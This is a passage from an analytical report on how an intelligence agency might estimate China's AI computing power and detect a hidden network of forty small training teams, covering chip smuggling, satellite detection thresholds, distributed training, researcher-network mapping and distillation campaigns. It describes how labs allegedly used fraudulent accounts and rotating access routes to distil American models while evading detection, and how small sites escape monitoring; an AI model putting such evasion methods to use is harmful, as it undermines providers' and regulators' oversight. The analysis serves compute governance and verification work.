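| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Indictments and journalism |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | Tender documents and press reports |

The figure for legal imports is the firmest, since the sellers are public companies. The A100 is the main source of doubt, because Nvidia sold it worldwide before the export controls of October 2022 and analysts have to estimate how many went to China. A policy decision could also change the legal import figure faster than any other. ChinaTalk left out pending orders for Nvidia's H200 because regulators had not settled them. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that exports of three million H200s in 2026 would give China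 more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100 equivalents from Chinese makers. The number of chips is reasonably well known, but whether they perform as advertised is less certain. Analysts can check production figures against the supply of the scarcest component, which for Huawei is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. For 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's production at under 4 percent of Nvidia's. Feith, in a Hudson Institute publication, cites an estimate of 1 to 2 percent of total US production, rather than of Nvidia's alone.

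### Estimating a trade that nobody reports

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed public estimate of chip smuggling into China. It puts the total at 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, about a third of China's computing power, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and reach a user in China, so the researchers estimated the trade at both points.

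For exports, they listed cases from indictments and investigative reporting, totalling nearly 300,000 H100e. Two cases make up most of this. US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company, though the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of them to China. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could account for the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

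The researchers then had to guess what share of smuggling is detected. They chose 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This guess adds more uncertainty than anything else in this part of the estimate. Before any discount for false allegations, 300,000 known chips would imply a total of 375,000 if investigators detect 80 percent of smuggling, and 3 million if they detect 10 percent.

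At the Chinese end, the researchers multiplied the number of vendors by the chips each sells in a year. They allowed for 38 to 150 vendors in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. This gives a central estimate of 700,000 H100e, against 530,000 from the export end. Averaging the two produced a narrower range than either had, which is justified only if their errors are unrelated, but both rely heavily on the same few newspapers and prosecutors. The agreement with other estimates is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI and ChinaTalk both borrowed from an earlier calculation by CNAS.

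Estimates of chip smuggling have tended to rise as cases came to light. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* put smuggling in 2024 at tens of thousands of high-performance chips, while the newer report puts it at 169,000. ChinaTalk raised its central estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e because of the Supermicro case alone.

Customs records can help detect smuggling even when no one is caught. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's trade analysis. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the difference would buy roughly 180,000 H100e. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, but this gap is large and there is an obvious motive to smuggle servers.

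### Chips that China uses but does not hold

A Chinese developer can rent chips in another country without breaking US export rules if neither the customer nor the use is restricted. ChinaTalk calls this channel "the mother of all uncertainties". It makes its estimate by adding up the likely capacity of known foreign clusters, then multiplying the total to allow for undiscovered capacity. Among the known clusters, the ByteDance and Oracle project in Johor, Malaysia, is the biggest unknown. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

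Those companies' customer accounts contain at least part of the answer, so this is a secret in Nye's sense, and Americans hold some of it. Public databases can't fill the gap. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks chip ownership and warns that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. Purchases by foreign subsidiaries complicate the count further. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reports a surge in chip orders to Southeast Asia, where many Chinese subsidiaries are located, but says it is unclear how many chips Chinese firms obtained this way.

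ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use the rented chips for large training runs, because signals take too long to travel. A reader commenting on the article objected that this delay is no real barrier, and that Chinese rules on sending user data abroad are a more likely one. The reader seems right about the delay when a run stays inside one foreign data centre, because the chips exchange data with each other there and only the instructions and results cross a border. An analyst who accepts ChinaTalk's view will exclude more than a third of the 2.8 million from China's training capacity.

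### Checking the total

In a companion ChinaTalk article, also titled *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino worked from demand. He estimated the computing China needs to train and run its models, allowed for idle chips, and also reached about 2.8 million H100e. The two authors compared notes only after finishing, but their estimates may match partly by luck. Corvino assumes that 10 to 30 percent of China's chips are running at a given moment, and each percentage point changes the total by about 186,000 H100e.

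*China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports an official figure of 788 exaFLOP per second for June 2025, from a Chinese industry conference, and a forecast of 1,037 for the end of that year. (An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ FLOP.) Another reader of the ChinaTalk article cited a government speech that gives about 1,590 for the end of the year. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for an H100, that would be 1.6 million H100e, close to the total of 1.8 million for ChinaTalk's first three channels. However, the official total would have had to double in six months and exceed the forecast by half. The two official counts may have included different machines.

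Published shares of world computing power also differ less than they seem to. ChinaTalk gives China more than 12 percent, while Epoch AI's analysis of customs records gives it about 10 percent of the AI computing power installed since 2022. ChinaTalk's figure includes rented chips, and without them it falls to about 9 percent of the world's 20 million H100 equivalents. Any such figure dates quickly, because the computing power that chipmakers sell worldwide each quarter is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

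### From a satellite picture to a number of chips

Epoch AI's researchers find large data centres by starting with news, company documents and building permits, then searching satellite images for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. Older images show when builders cleared the land and put on the roofs, so analysts can also estimate when each part of a site began operating.

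The size of a site's cooling plant gives a rough limit on the power of the machines inside, because nearly all the electricity that a chip consumes turns into heat. An analyst who knows what kind of chip the machines use can then estimate how many there are. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* combines this method with company disclosures and data on chip supply and efficiency to estimate that the computing equipment at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia can draw 170 megawatts (MW) and provides 81,000 H100e.

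The estimate depends heavily on which chip the analyst assumes. An H100 and its share of the server draw roughly one kilowatt, so an analyst who measured 170 MW correctly but assumed that Horinger used H100s would arrive at 170,000 H100e. That is twice Epoch AI's estimate, because Huawei's Ascend chips do less calculation for the same electricity. Even the mistaken figure would be only about 15 percent of the capacity of the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and Epoch AI's estimate is 7 percent of it.

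These surveys cover only part of the hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had located the sites of 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, though it was looking only for large facilities. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese cluster data as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. Epoch AI acknowledges in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that its survey misses many sites below 100 MW, which could add up to a significant amount. It also says that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who uses it.

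The number of sites counted also depends on how a site is defined. Epoch AI's *Data centers* groups buildings into one data centre if they share an owner or operator and are, as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart. The forty linked teams in the constructed example have different owners, so they would count as separate sites even if several were neighbours.

### How likely is a hidden data centre to be found?

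Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, examined how well various detection methods would work on facilities of different sizes. They were studying how to enforce a future AI treaty, but satellite surveillance works the same way without one. They conclude that sites with about 10,000 H100e are mostly detectable if the owner does not try to hide them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size.

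The reasoning again rests on cooling. A site with 10,000 H100e draws about 10 MW and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, which look out of place on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 H100e, the usual cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel. Electricity records are also less informative for smaller sites, because many more data centres draw similar amounts of power. The paper cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

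The experimental evidence is thin. Joshua Clymer built a classifier that looks for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every facility above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten stress that their threshold depends on this single open study, that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods. But they also cannot rule out that a state could conceal sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

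In the constructed example, the agency's 10,000-chip alarm threshold is defensible because public methods stop working well at roughly that size. A team with 800 chips would draw about 0.8 MW, and lowering the threshold would change little if the agency had no better way to detect such a site.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much hardware could escape a much stricter system. In its scenario Plan A, the United States and China agree to place their AI chips in data centres that each side can inspect. A comment on the group's *Additional research for Plan A* quotes its estimate that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it began diverting chips a year before the deal. The range is an 80 percent interval and assumes that both governments act competently. Astral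 Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who contributed to the scenario, describes inspectors using customer records and the visibility of giant sites to trace about 98.5 percent of existing chips.

The 32,000 chips in the constructed example would be 0.16 percent of a world stock of 20 million, near the bottom of that range. An agency without a treaty would have less access than Plan A assumes, so it should expect to miss more. Neither study gives the probability that an agency today would find a particular site. The 98.5 percent figure is a share of all chips, most of which are at sites their owners do not hide, so it can't be used as that probability.

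The network would not stand out in the national total either, because the range of estimates for smuggled chips alone is 1.3 million H100e wide, about forty times the network's hardware. If the teams use legally imported chips, the agency may already have counted them all without knowing that they are part of one network.

### What forty teams could train

To convert hardware into training compute, an analyst multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the fraction of that speed they achieve in practice, and the length of the run. In the constructed example each chip can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, achieves 40 percent of that, and runs for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. One team therefore produces

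800 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

and forty teams produce about 10²⁶. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4 in 2025. Both are past yardsticks, and the frontier has since moved on.

The total compute of forty teams doesn't measure how much of their work goes into one model. If none of it combines, the network has forty separate runs, each with about an eighth of GPT-4's compute. If 30 percent combines, the largest effective run is about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, somewhat above GPT-4. If all of it combines, the network has five times GPT-4's compute but a fifth of Grok 4's. The network would need 450 days to match Grok 4 if all the work combined, and more than four years if 30 percent did.

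An analyst will be unsure of the other inputs as well. Suppose she knows the number of chips only to within a factor of 1.5 either way, thinks they ran at 25 to 45 percent of peak performance, and thinks the run lasted 60 to 120 days. Her total then ranges from about 3 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, before she considers how much of that computing was combined. An honest estimate would give this range and state the assumption about combination separately, because that assumption depends on different evidence.

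On the same assumptions, Horinger, one of the known large sites, could alone produce about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. That is two and a half times as much as all forty teams together, and its chips are already in one place. Huawei probably uses much of Horinger's capacity for other work, and the assumed 40 percent may be too high for Ascend chips. Still, an agency with limited staff has good reason to look at Horinger first.

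### How well can separate sites train one model?

Training one model at several sites is difficult because the chips' copies of its parameters have to be kept in sync. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. In ordinary training, the chips combine their corrections after every step, which a large cluster can complete in seconds. Over a connection that carries one gigabyte per second, a full exchange would take more than three minutes.

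Developers can reduce this burden by letting each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. The copies diverge in the meantime, so infrequent exchanges can waste some of the work. Google DeepMind's Streaming DiLoCo, discussed in *Import AI 398* (Clark, 2025), sends the changes in parts while the chips carry on calculating. The researchers reported results similar to ordinary training with about a hundredth of the bandwidth, but on models with only a few billion parameters, and they called for work on how such methods should scale. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, still expects distributed training to spread, which he notes would be inconvenient for policies that try to control AI.

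The public decentralised training runs are small by frontier standards. Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly one three-hundredth of the compute used for GPT-4. In 2025 the company used scattered chips to refine an existing 32-billion-parameter model, a task that is easier to divide than pre-training. Large companies have done far more across their own sites. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model in several data centres, but it owned the chips and the fast links between them.

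*China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post from the data centre services company Introl, reports much higher efficiency for a Chinese network that opened in December 2025 and connects 40 cities with dedicated optical fibre. The network supposedly achieves 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data centre. If that held for training a frontier model, an agency would have to treat much of the connected hardware as one site. But the claim is unverified, and a figure for a network's efficiency does not show that anyone has trained such a model on it. The figure also has little bearing on teams that rely on ordinary internet connections.

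This evidence makes it hard to defend the assumption that the forty teams in the constructed example fully combine their efforts. The 30 percent case is an illustration, not a measured rate. It could mean that twelve teams train together with no loss, or that all forty take part and lose 70 percent of their effort. Separate runs by each team need no technical advance, so they are the natural starting assumption until the agency finds evidence of closer links.

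Any warning system that assesses each site separately would become less reliable if distributed training improved. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that facilities with about 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run. They prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres, partly for this reason and partly because so few companies make the chips. But they expect developers to train in a few big data centres as long as no agreement forbids it. Splitting a run among dozens of small sites currently causes delays and requires extra engineering for little benefit, which is some reason to doubt that anyone is doing it on a large scale.

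### Why compute does not settle ability

A hardware estimate gives an upper limit on the size of a rival's next training run, but turning that into a limit on ability requires an assumption about methods. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would achieve what previously took 3 × 10²⁶, the same gain as tripling the number of chips. A developer can also start from an open-weight model, as the forty teams do, or use distillation, so that someone else has already done part of the computation.

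Other errors make hardware look more useful than it is. The chips inside China belong to many owners, and many are serving customers or sitting idle, so nobody can use them all for one training run. If someone could, ChinaTalk's 1.8 million H100e would produce about 5.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days at 40 percent of peak speed, more than ten times the compute used to train Grok 4. Under Corvino's central assumption that a fifth of the chips are running at any given moment, the total falls to about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP for all uses, including chatbot queries. ChinaTalk also doesn't subtract chips that have burned out.

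The compute used to run a model is the hardest part to include in such a calculation. Two countries with equally good models may get different results if one can devote more compute to each answer. FLOP counts are a poor measure of the capacity to run models, since memory and the links between chips also limit speed. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running AI agents, which carry out tasks with many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

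Being spread out is also much less of a handicap for running a model than for training one. As a rule of thumb, a model needs about two FLOP per parameter for each token it produces. If a team's 800 chips achieve a tenth of their peak speed, they can produce about 400,000 tokens a second with a model of 100 billion parameters. Forty teams can produce 16 million, and they need no fast connection between them because each runs its own copy. An agency could correctly rule out the network as a place to train a frontier model and still underestimate how much work the network could do with one that somebody else had published.

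## Following people, code and shared models

An analyst can map the network of developers to find out which teams work together and where their ideas come from, which a count of chips can't show. The map has a point for each team or person and a line for each sign of cooperation. Many of those signs are public, because developers publish papers, advertise jobs and share code for their own reasons.

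### What the public traces reveal

The analyst might start from one of the university teams in the constructed example. Its papers list co-authors and their employers, which gives her the first links on the map. But papers appear months after the work, and many Chinese researchers' names are identical when written in Latin letters. A program that matches records by name alone will merge three people called Wei Wang into one person with all their connections. To avoid this, analysts compare employers, email addresses and research subjects before deciding that two records refer to the same person, a step they call entity resolution.

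Job moves show up when someone's next paper or professional networking profile lists a new employer. Code gives more detail, because Git, the standard tool for recording changes to software, stores a name, an email address and a time with each change. But contributors can enter any name they like, outsiders can't see private repositories, and a stranger who corrects one typo also counts as a contributor.

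Analysts can also trace a model to the one it was built from. Developers often name that earlier model, and an analyst can check the claim by comparing the two models' parameters, since refinement usually changes them only slightly. She has to distinguish copied parameters, which save a developer the whole training run, from a copied architecture, which is only the design of the calculation and saves some engineering. Hannas and Chang (2023), in *Risk, alignment, and guarding against doomsday scenarios*, described the Chinese model Yi as a "rebadged version" of the architecture of Meta's Llama, but Yi's developer said that it had trained the parameters itself.

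Grants and purchase records can show that teams share a funder, but they list only the body that signed the contract, which may be a reseller or a university purchasing office. An analyst can be more confident of a connection when different kinds of evidence support it, for example when an engineer changes teams and her old team's unpublished code appears at the new one two months later.

### CSET's watchboard

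CSET, the Georgetown research centre, has tried to do this systematically for China. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) describes a prototype "watchboard", a database with automatic alerts meant to reveal who in China is taking steps towards general AI. The researchers began with about thirty organisations working on mainstream machine learning, brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces. They added Chinese presenters at AGI conferences since 2009, authors from Chinese academic journals, and scientists at brain-inspired AI institutes, whose affiliations they checked against email addresses. They could then use these records to map networks by location, co-authorship and citations.

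The watchboard has two lists of indicators and one of keywords. The indicators include recruitment from abroad, larger budgets, new buildings, suspicious purchases and the "disappearance" of significant researchers. Other indicators are much too broad. An observer would expect "algorithmic advances" at any active laboratory, so that entry is a topic to read about and gives little help in choosing between different accounts of the laboratory.

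Programs search the database, scholarly collections and the news for the keywords in Chinese and English. Hannas and colleagues call the lists a first attempt and invite experts to improve them. The keywords include "cyborg" and "brain transplant" but not "large language model" or "distillation", although the same study describes several Chinese language models. The list expands RSI, which in AI usually stands for recursive self-improvement, as "relative strength index", a measure used by stock traders. It translates "architecture search", an automated way to design neural networks, with the Chinese word for the architecture of buildings. Such errors give analysts irrelevant results and can hide the papers they want.

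The project cites Xiamen University as an example of a success. A 2017 survey of AGI projects had dropped the university after an earlier programme there ended. When Hannas and colleagues searched again in 2021, they found a new AI institute and many papers written with major developers, including 93 with Tencent, 46 with Huawei and 24 with Baidu. They acknowledge that the papers prove only collaboration and that they found no "hot" AGI programme, but they say this is probably "a distinction without a difference". That conclusion goes too far, because many universities write papers with Tencent, and without a comparison with similar universities it is hard to tell whether 93 is unusual.

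Wuhan is their example of a failure. They noticed only in mid-2021 that a school at Wuhan University had produced more AI papers in Chinese journals than any other organisation in 2015, and the second most in 2020. Earlier, while adding up Chinese grants for brain-related AI, they had left out two to Wuhan scientists because the sums were so unusual. One was worth $10.2 million, more than all 69 of the 2018 grants they did count. Analysts routinely remove outliers so that one odd value doesn't distort an average, but an outlier may also be a sign of a new centre of activity.

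Still, Wuhan's output was a less obvious warning than it appears in hindsight. The school is best known for library and information science, and a paper count measures activity rather than progress. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI were founded in 2023, in Hangzhou and Beijing, so no list from 2022 could have included them. Hannas and colleagues concede that they may have overlooked something important in a provincial laboratory or "hiding in plain sight".

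The proposed watchboard would need a staff of about eleven, most of them with good Chinese. Such people are scarce. Hannas and Chang, who used to manage the CIA's open-source collection on Chinese science, told the US Senate in 2023 that the United States probably had fewer than 100 qualified analysts of Chinese science and technology, while China had some 100,000 people following foreign science. The American category is narrower than the Chinese one, and both witnesses were asking for a national centre to do this work. Even so, a shortage of readers would explain why specialists who had followed Chinese AI for years missed the publicly announced opening of a computing centre in Wuhan in May 2021.

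### Seeing members and seeing links

Suppose that each of the forty teams in the constructed example has a 5 percent chance of coming to the agency's attention in a given year, and that finding one does not affect the chance of finding another. The chance that at least one comes to its attention is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87.

Despite the 87 percent chance of detection, the agency notices only two teams on average, and it may not know that they belong to anything larger.

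Now suppose the agency works much harder and identifies each team with probability 0.3. It will find twelve of the forty on average. To draw a line between two teams from public records, the analyst has to know both of them, and the chance of that is

0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

If the network has 100 links, her map will contain twelve teams and about nine links, even if she spots every link between teams she knows. She could reasonably report that the country has a dozen small AI groups that have little to do with each other. She would have to identify about 71 percent of the teams to see half of the links.

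Both calculations unrealistically treat each discovery as independent. Teams that share code tend to be discovered together, because whoever finds the code also finds its contributors. Suppose the forty teams form eight groups of five, and discovering any team exposes the other four in its group. Each team still has a 5 percent chance of discovery, but the agency now has only eight independent chances, so the probability of finding any team falls from 87 to 34 percent. If a single repository would expose all forty, the probability is 5 percent. The average number of teams found is two in every case, but with larger groups the agency finds teams less often and finds more of them at once.

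The same dependence helps the agency map the links. Suppose 80 of the 100 links run inside the groups of five and 20 run between them. If the agency identifies each group with probability 0.3, it will see about 24 of the links inside groups and two of those between them, or 26 in all. An agency is therefore more likely to miss a tightly knit network completely, but it will learn much more if it finds any part of it.

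Some teams are also easier to find than others. An analyst will find teams that publish in English and want attention before she finds a quiet team whose code everyone else uses. She will see more than 9 percent of the links if the best-connected teams are also the most visible, and fewer if they are discreet, but she can't tell from the map alone which is true.

### Downloading a head start

Even a complete map of who works with whom would miss some transfers of ability, because a team can acquire much of another's work by downloading a file. The training run calculated earlier would take 800 chips seven months. If the team instead downloads an open-weight model of the same size and refines it on a billion tokens, a ten-thousandth of the original text, the same chips need about half an hour. Developers try many variants, and refinement by trial and error also uses compute to generate the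 attempts, but the work still fits on hardware the team already has.

Teams that start from the same model can also merge their modified versions. If one team has improved the model's mathematics and another its Japanese, averaging the two sets of parameters sometimes produces a model with some of both improvements. The teams only need to exchange a file once, without the regular synchronisation that distributed training requires. In 2024 Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, used an automated search for good ways to merge models to build a Japanese-language model that could do mathematics.

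The base models can be very large. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it the largest open language model to date, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. At two bytes per parameter it takes up 5.6 terabytes. 800 H100s have about 64 terabytes of memory, so any one of the forty teams could run it. The network would still depend on whoever supplies the base model. If Moonshot or Alibaba stopped publishing, the teams would keep the versions they had but would have to find their next big improvement elsewhere, and open-weight models already trail the best closed ones by some months.

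### Distillation

Distillation works even on a model whose parameters a developer can't download. The developer only has to send it many questions and train a weaker model on the answers. If the answers include the reasoning steps, the weaker model can learn those too. Large developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with the company's Claude models. The figures are Anthropic's own, and Fortune (2026) reported them as allegations. In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, with 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The letter also asked Congress to penalise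 Chinese laboratories and close gaps in the chip controls, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Anthropic therefore had something to gain from the accusation, though it also held the account records.

Distillation takes little compute. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, a figure assumed for illustration, the total would be 32 billion tokens. One team in the constructed example could train a 100-billion-parameter model on all of them in about 17 hours. The text would fit on a laptop, so one team could collect it and the other thirty-nine could copy it. But 32 billion tokens is only 0.3 percent of a 10-trillion-token training run, and a model that has learned little from ordinary text will not become strong from the answers alone.

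The Alibaba figures average about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or roughly 26 a day. A busy programmer could easily make that many, so a per-account limit would have the same weakness as the per-site chip threshold. Providers have to look for what the accounts have in common. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began sharing data on suspected distillation in April, according to The Insider.

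### How good is the evidence?

The dispute sharpened with Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model through an internal platform that could switch between several access routes to avoid detection. A statistical analysis from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers. Web pages contain many of Claude's answers, so a model can pick up the name without anyone deliberately distilling Claude. A rate well above that of similar models would be harder to explain this way. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reports that researchers said the claim lacked evidence and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. Those innovations don't rule out distillation, since Moonshot could have designed a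 better model and also trained it on Claude's answers.

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (8 September 2026), the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models, "likely" with the Chinese government's awareness. The companies allegedly used resellers known as "transfer stations" and spread their requests over several providers to avoid detection by any one of them.

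Some of the details are inconsistent. The NSA, CISA and the FBI say that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and they date R1 to early 2025. The list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. Later versions of V3 might explain part of this, but both models still came out after the period the agencies give. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published with open weights under a licence that permits almost any use. The central accusation could still be true, but these errors make it hard for outsiders to know which entries rest on good evidence.

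The agencies also call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, inferring this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale is a poor guide to how much distillation matters. The agencies count the extracted data in billions of tokens, while pre-training takes trillions, but a small set of excellent examples can still change a model's behaviour a great deal. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the distilled data, which the accused companies are in the best position to do.

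The companies' representatives did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's questions about the statement, according to *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026). A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy called it a "deliberate attack" on the progress of China's AI industry. Alibaba had also not answered the state-run Global Times about Anthropic's June accusation. In the newspaper's article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". He has a point about the technique, since Elon Musk admitted in court to having used OpenAI's output to train xAI's models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse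 Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. But neither Tian's remarks nor the embassy's address the alleged fraudulent accounts.

Some Chinese companies probably distilled American models on a large scale, given the account data that Anthropic describes and the agencies' willingness to name companies and methods. But these sources may overlap, because the agencies could have got much of their information from the American developers. How much the Chinese models gained is far less certain. An analyst who attributes all of K3's ability to distillation will underrate Moonshot's engineers and overestimate how much a ban on its accounts would set the company back.

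### Systems built from other developers' models

The forty teams might also route work among other developers' models without training any themselves. Sakana AI describes its Fugu Ultra as a system of this kind, and claims that the models achieve more when coordinated than any one of them does alone.

This is a company's claim about its own product, but the idea is plausible. Suppose three models each solve half of a set of problems, and a program can reliably recognise a correct answer. Together the models will solve 87.5 percent of the problems if they fail independently, but only half if they all fail on the same ones.

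An earlier experiment, also Sakana's own, gives some idea of how much combining models helps. In 2025 the company allowed 250 attempts at each of 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. OpenAI's o4-mini found a correct answer to 23 percent of them by simple repetition and to 27.5 percent with a better search method. Adding models from Google and DeepSeek raised this to just over 30 percent, so the mixture of models accounted for less than half of the total improvement. A fair test of Fugu Ultra would likewise compare it with a single model given the same budget and an equally good search method.

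An intelligence agency would find the traces of such a system hard to interpret. Its developer may have no large model whose parameters the agency could compare with those of another model. Each supplier sees only the requests that reach its own model, and these look like ordinary business. To see the whole system, someone would have to combine the records of several competing companies, as the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend for detecting distillation.

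### What secret collection adds

Hannas and Chang argue that classified sources contribute relatively little to the understanding of foreign technology, and cite a figure of 85 percent for open sources. They say both the United States and China use this figure, but don't explain how anyone measured it. Their argument is convincing for published science but weaker for an unreleased model or a secret customer, which a developer has reason to keep out of the public record.

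Secret collection also changes the arithmetic of the map. From public records, the analyst in the constructed example could draw a link only if she had identified both teams. An engineer who agrees to talk, or an intercepted mailbox, can reveal a team's contacts even if she has never heard of them. If she had such access to every team that she identified with probability 0.3, she would see every link with at least one known end. The share of links she could see would rise from 9 percent to

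1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51.

No agency could recruit a source in all twelve teams, but even two or three well-connected ones would help. Intercepted communications can show who is in contact and how often, even when encryption hides what they write. Frequent contact may only mean that two engineers are friends, so the agency needs the text of their messages or a human source to learn what they are doing. A source can also describe failed experiments. But recruiting one can take years, and in the constructed example engineers change teams every year or two. Some of the people they work with may live in the United States, where the law limits what American agencies can collect.

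### When researchers stop publishing

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme. The watchboard's list of indicators includes the disappearance of researchers because it, too, may mean that work has become secret.

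A halt in publishing was a stronger sign of a secret government project in 1942 than it is in AI now. Nuclear fission was a small field whose leading scientists were well known, and several of them stopped publishing at the same time. AI researchers stop publishing because they join a company that guards its methods, because an idea didn't work, or because they have left research. In 2023 OpenAI withheld even the size of GPT-4, citing competition and safety. An analyst would need to know how often AI researchers normally stop publishing before she could infer much from one who does.

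When some teams stop publishing, they also distort the record of those that continue. In the constructed example, suppose this lowers the chance of identifying a team from 0.3 to 0.15. The analyst's map shrinks from twelve teams to six, but the share of links she can see falls from 9 percent to about 2 percent, because she must identify both teams to see a link between them. She may conclude that the network is breaking up when its members are working together as closely as before.

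Analysts can also lose access to the databases. Microsoft closed its Academic Graph, one of the watchboard's scholarly sources, at the end of 2021. In 2023 CNKI, the main Chinese journal database and another of its sources, cut off many foreign universities from parts of its collection. So if an American analyst finds fewer Chinese papers, the cause may be a change in access rather than in research. She can check by counting papers on an unrelated subject from the same source to see whether they fell too.

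### Suspicion of researchers by nationality

A database of Chinese scientists and their contacts can easily become a list of suspects. Hannas and colleagues address this objection briefly, acknowledging that watchboards can look like espionage and feed propaganda that portrays China as a victim of racism. They reply that China has monitored American science on a far larger scale since the 1950s, and that accurate data protect against exaggerated fears such as the supposed "missile gap" with the Soviet Union.

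This may be a fair answer to Beijing, but it does little for a researcher in Ohio whose name is in the database because she once spoke at an AGI conference in China. The indicators also include the recruitment of "returnees", people who come back to China after studying or working abroad. Hannas and colleagues want to report technology transfers that harm American interests to the authorities for legal action, so being listed could expose a person to more than scrutiny. The collapsed cases of the China Initiative show how such links can mislead prosecutors. In a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States, published in 2023, Yu Xie and colleagues found that 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers. The sample was not random, so the figure may not hold for the whole group, but the fear is hard to dismiss as Chinese propaganda.

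An agency can follow a network without treating nationality as evidence. Nearly everyone in a Chinese network is Chinese, but so is nearly everyone in the hospitals, banks and university groups that have nothing to do with it, so nationality doesn't help to tell them apart. Finding the same unpublished code in two places, or a grant from an unexplained source, might help. An agency could apply the same indicators to researchers of every origin, delete the names from leads that fail, and require separate evidence before any name goes to a prosecutor. It would lose some genuine leads, but it would also give researchers less reason to stop publishing and collaborating openly, which produces most of the public traces.

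## Testing the rival's models

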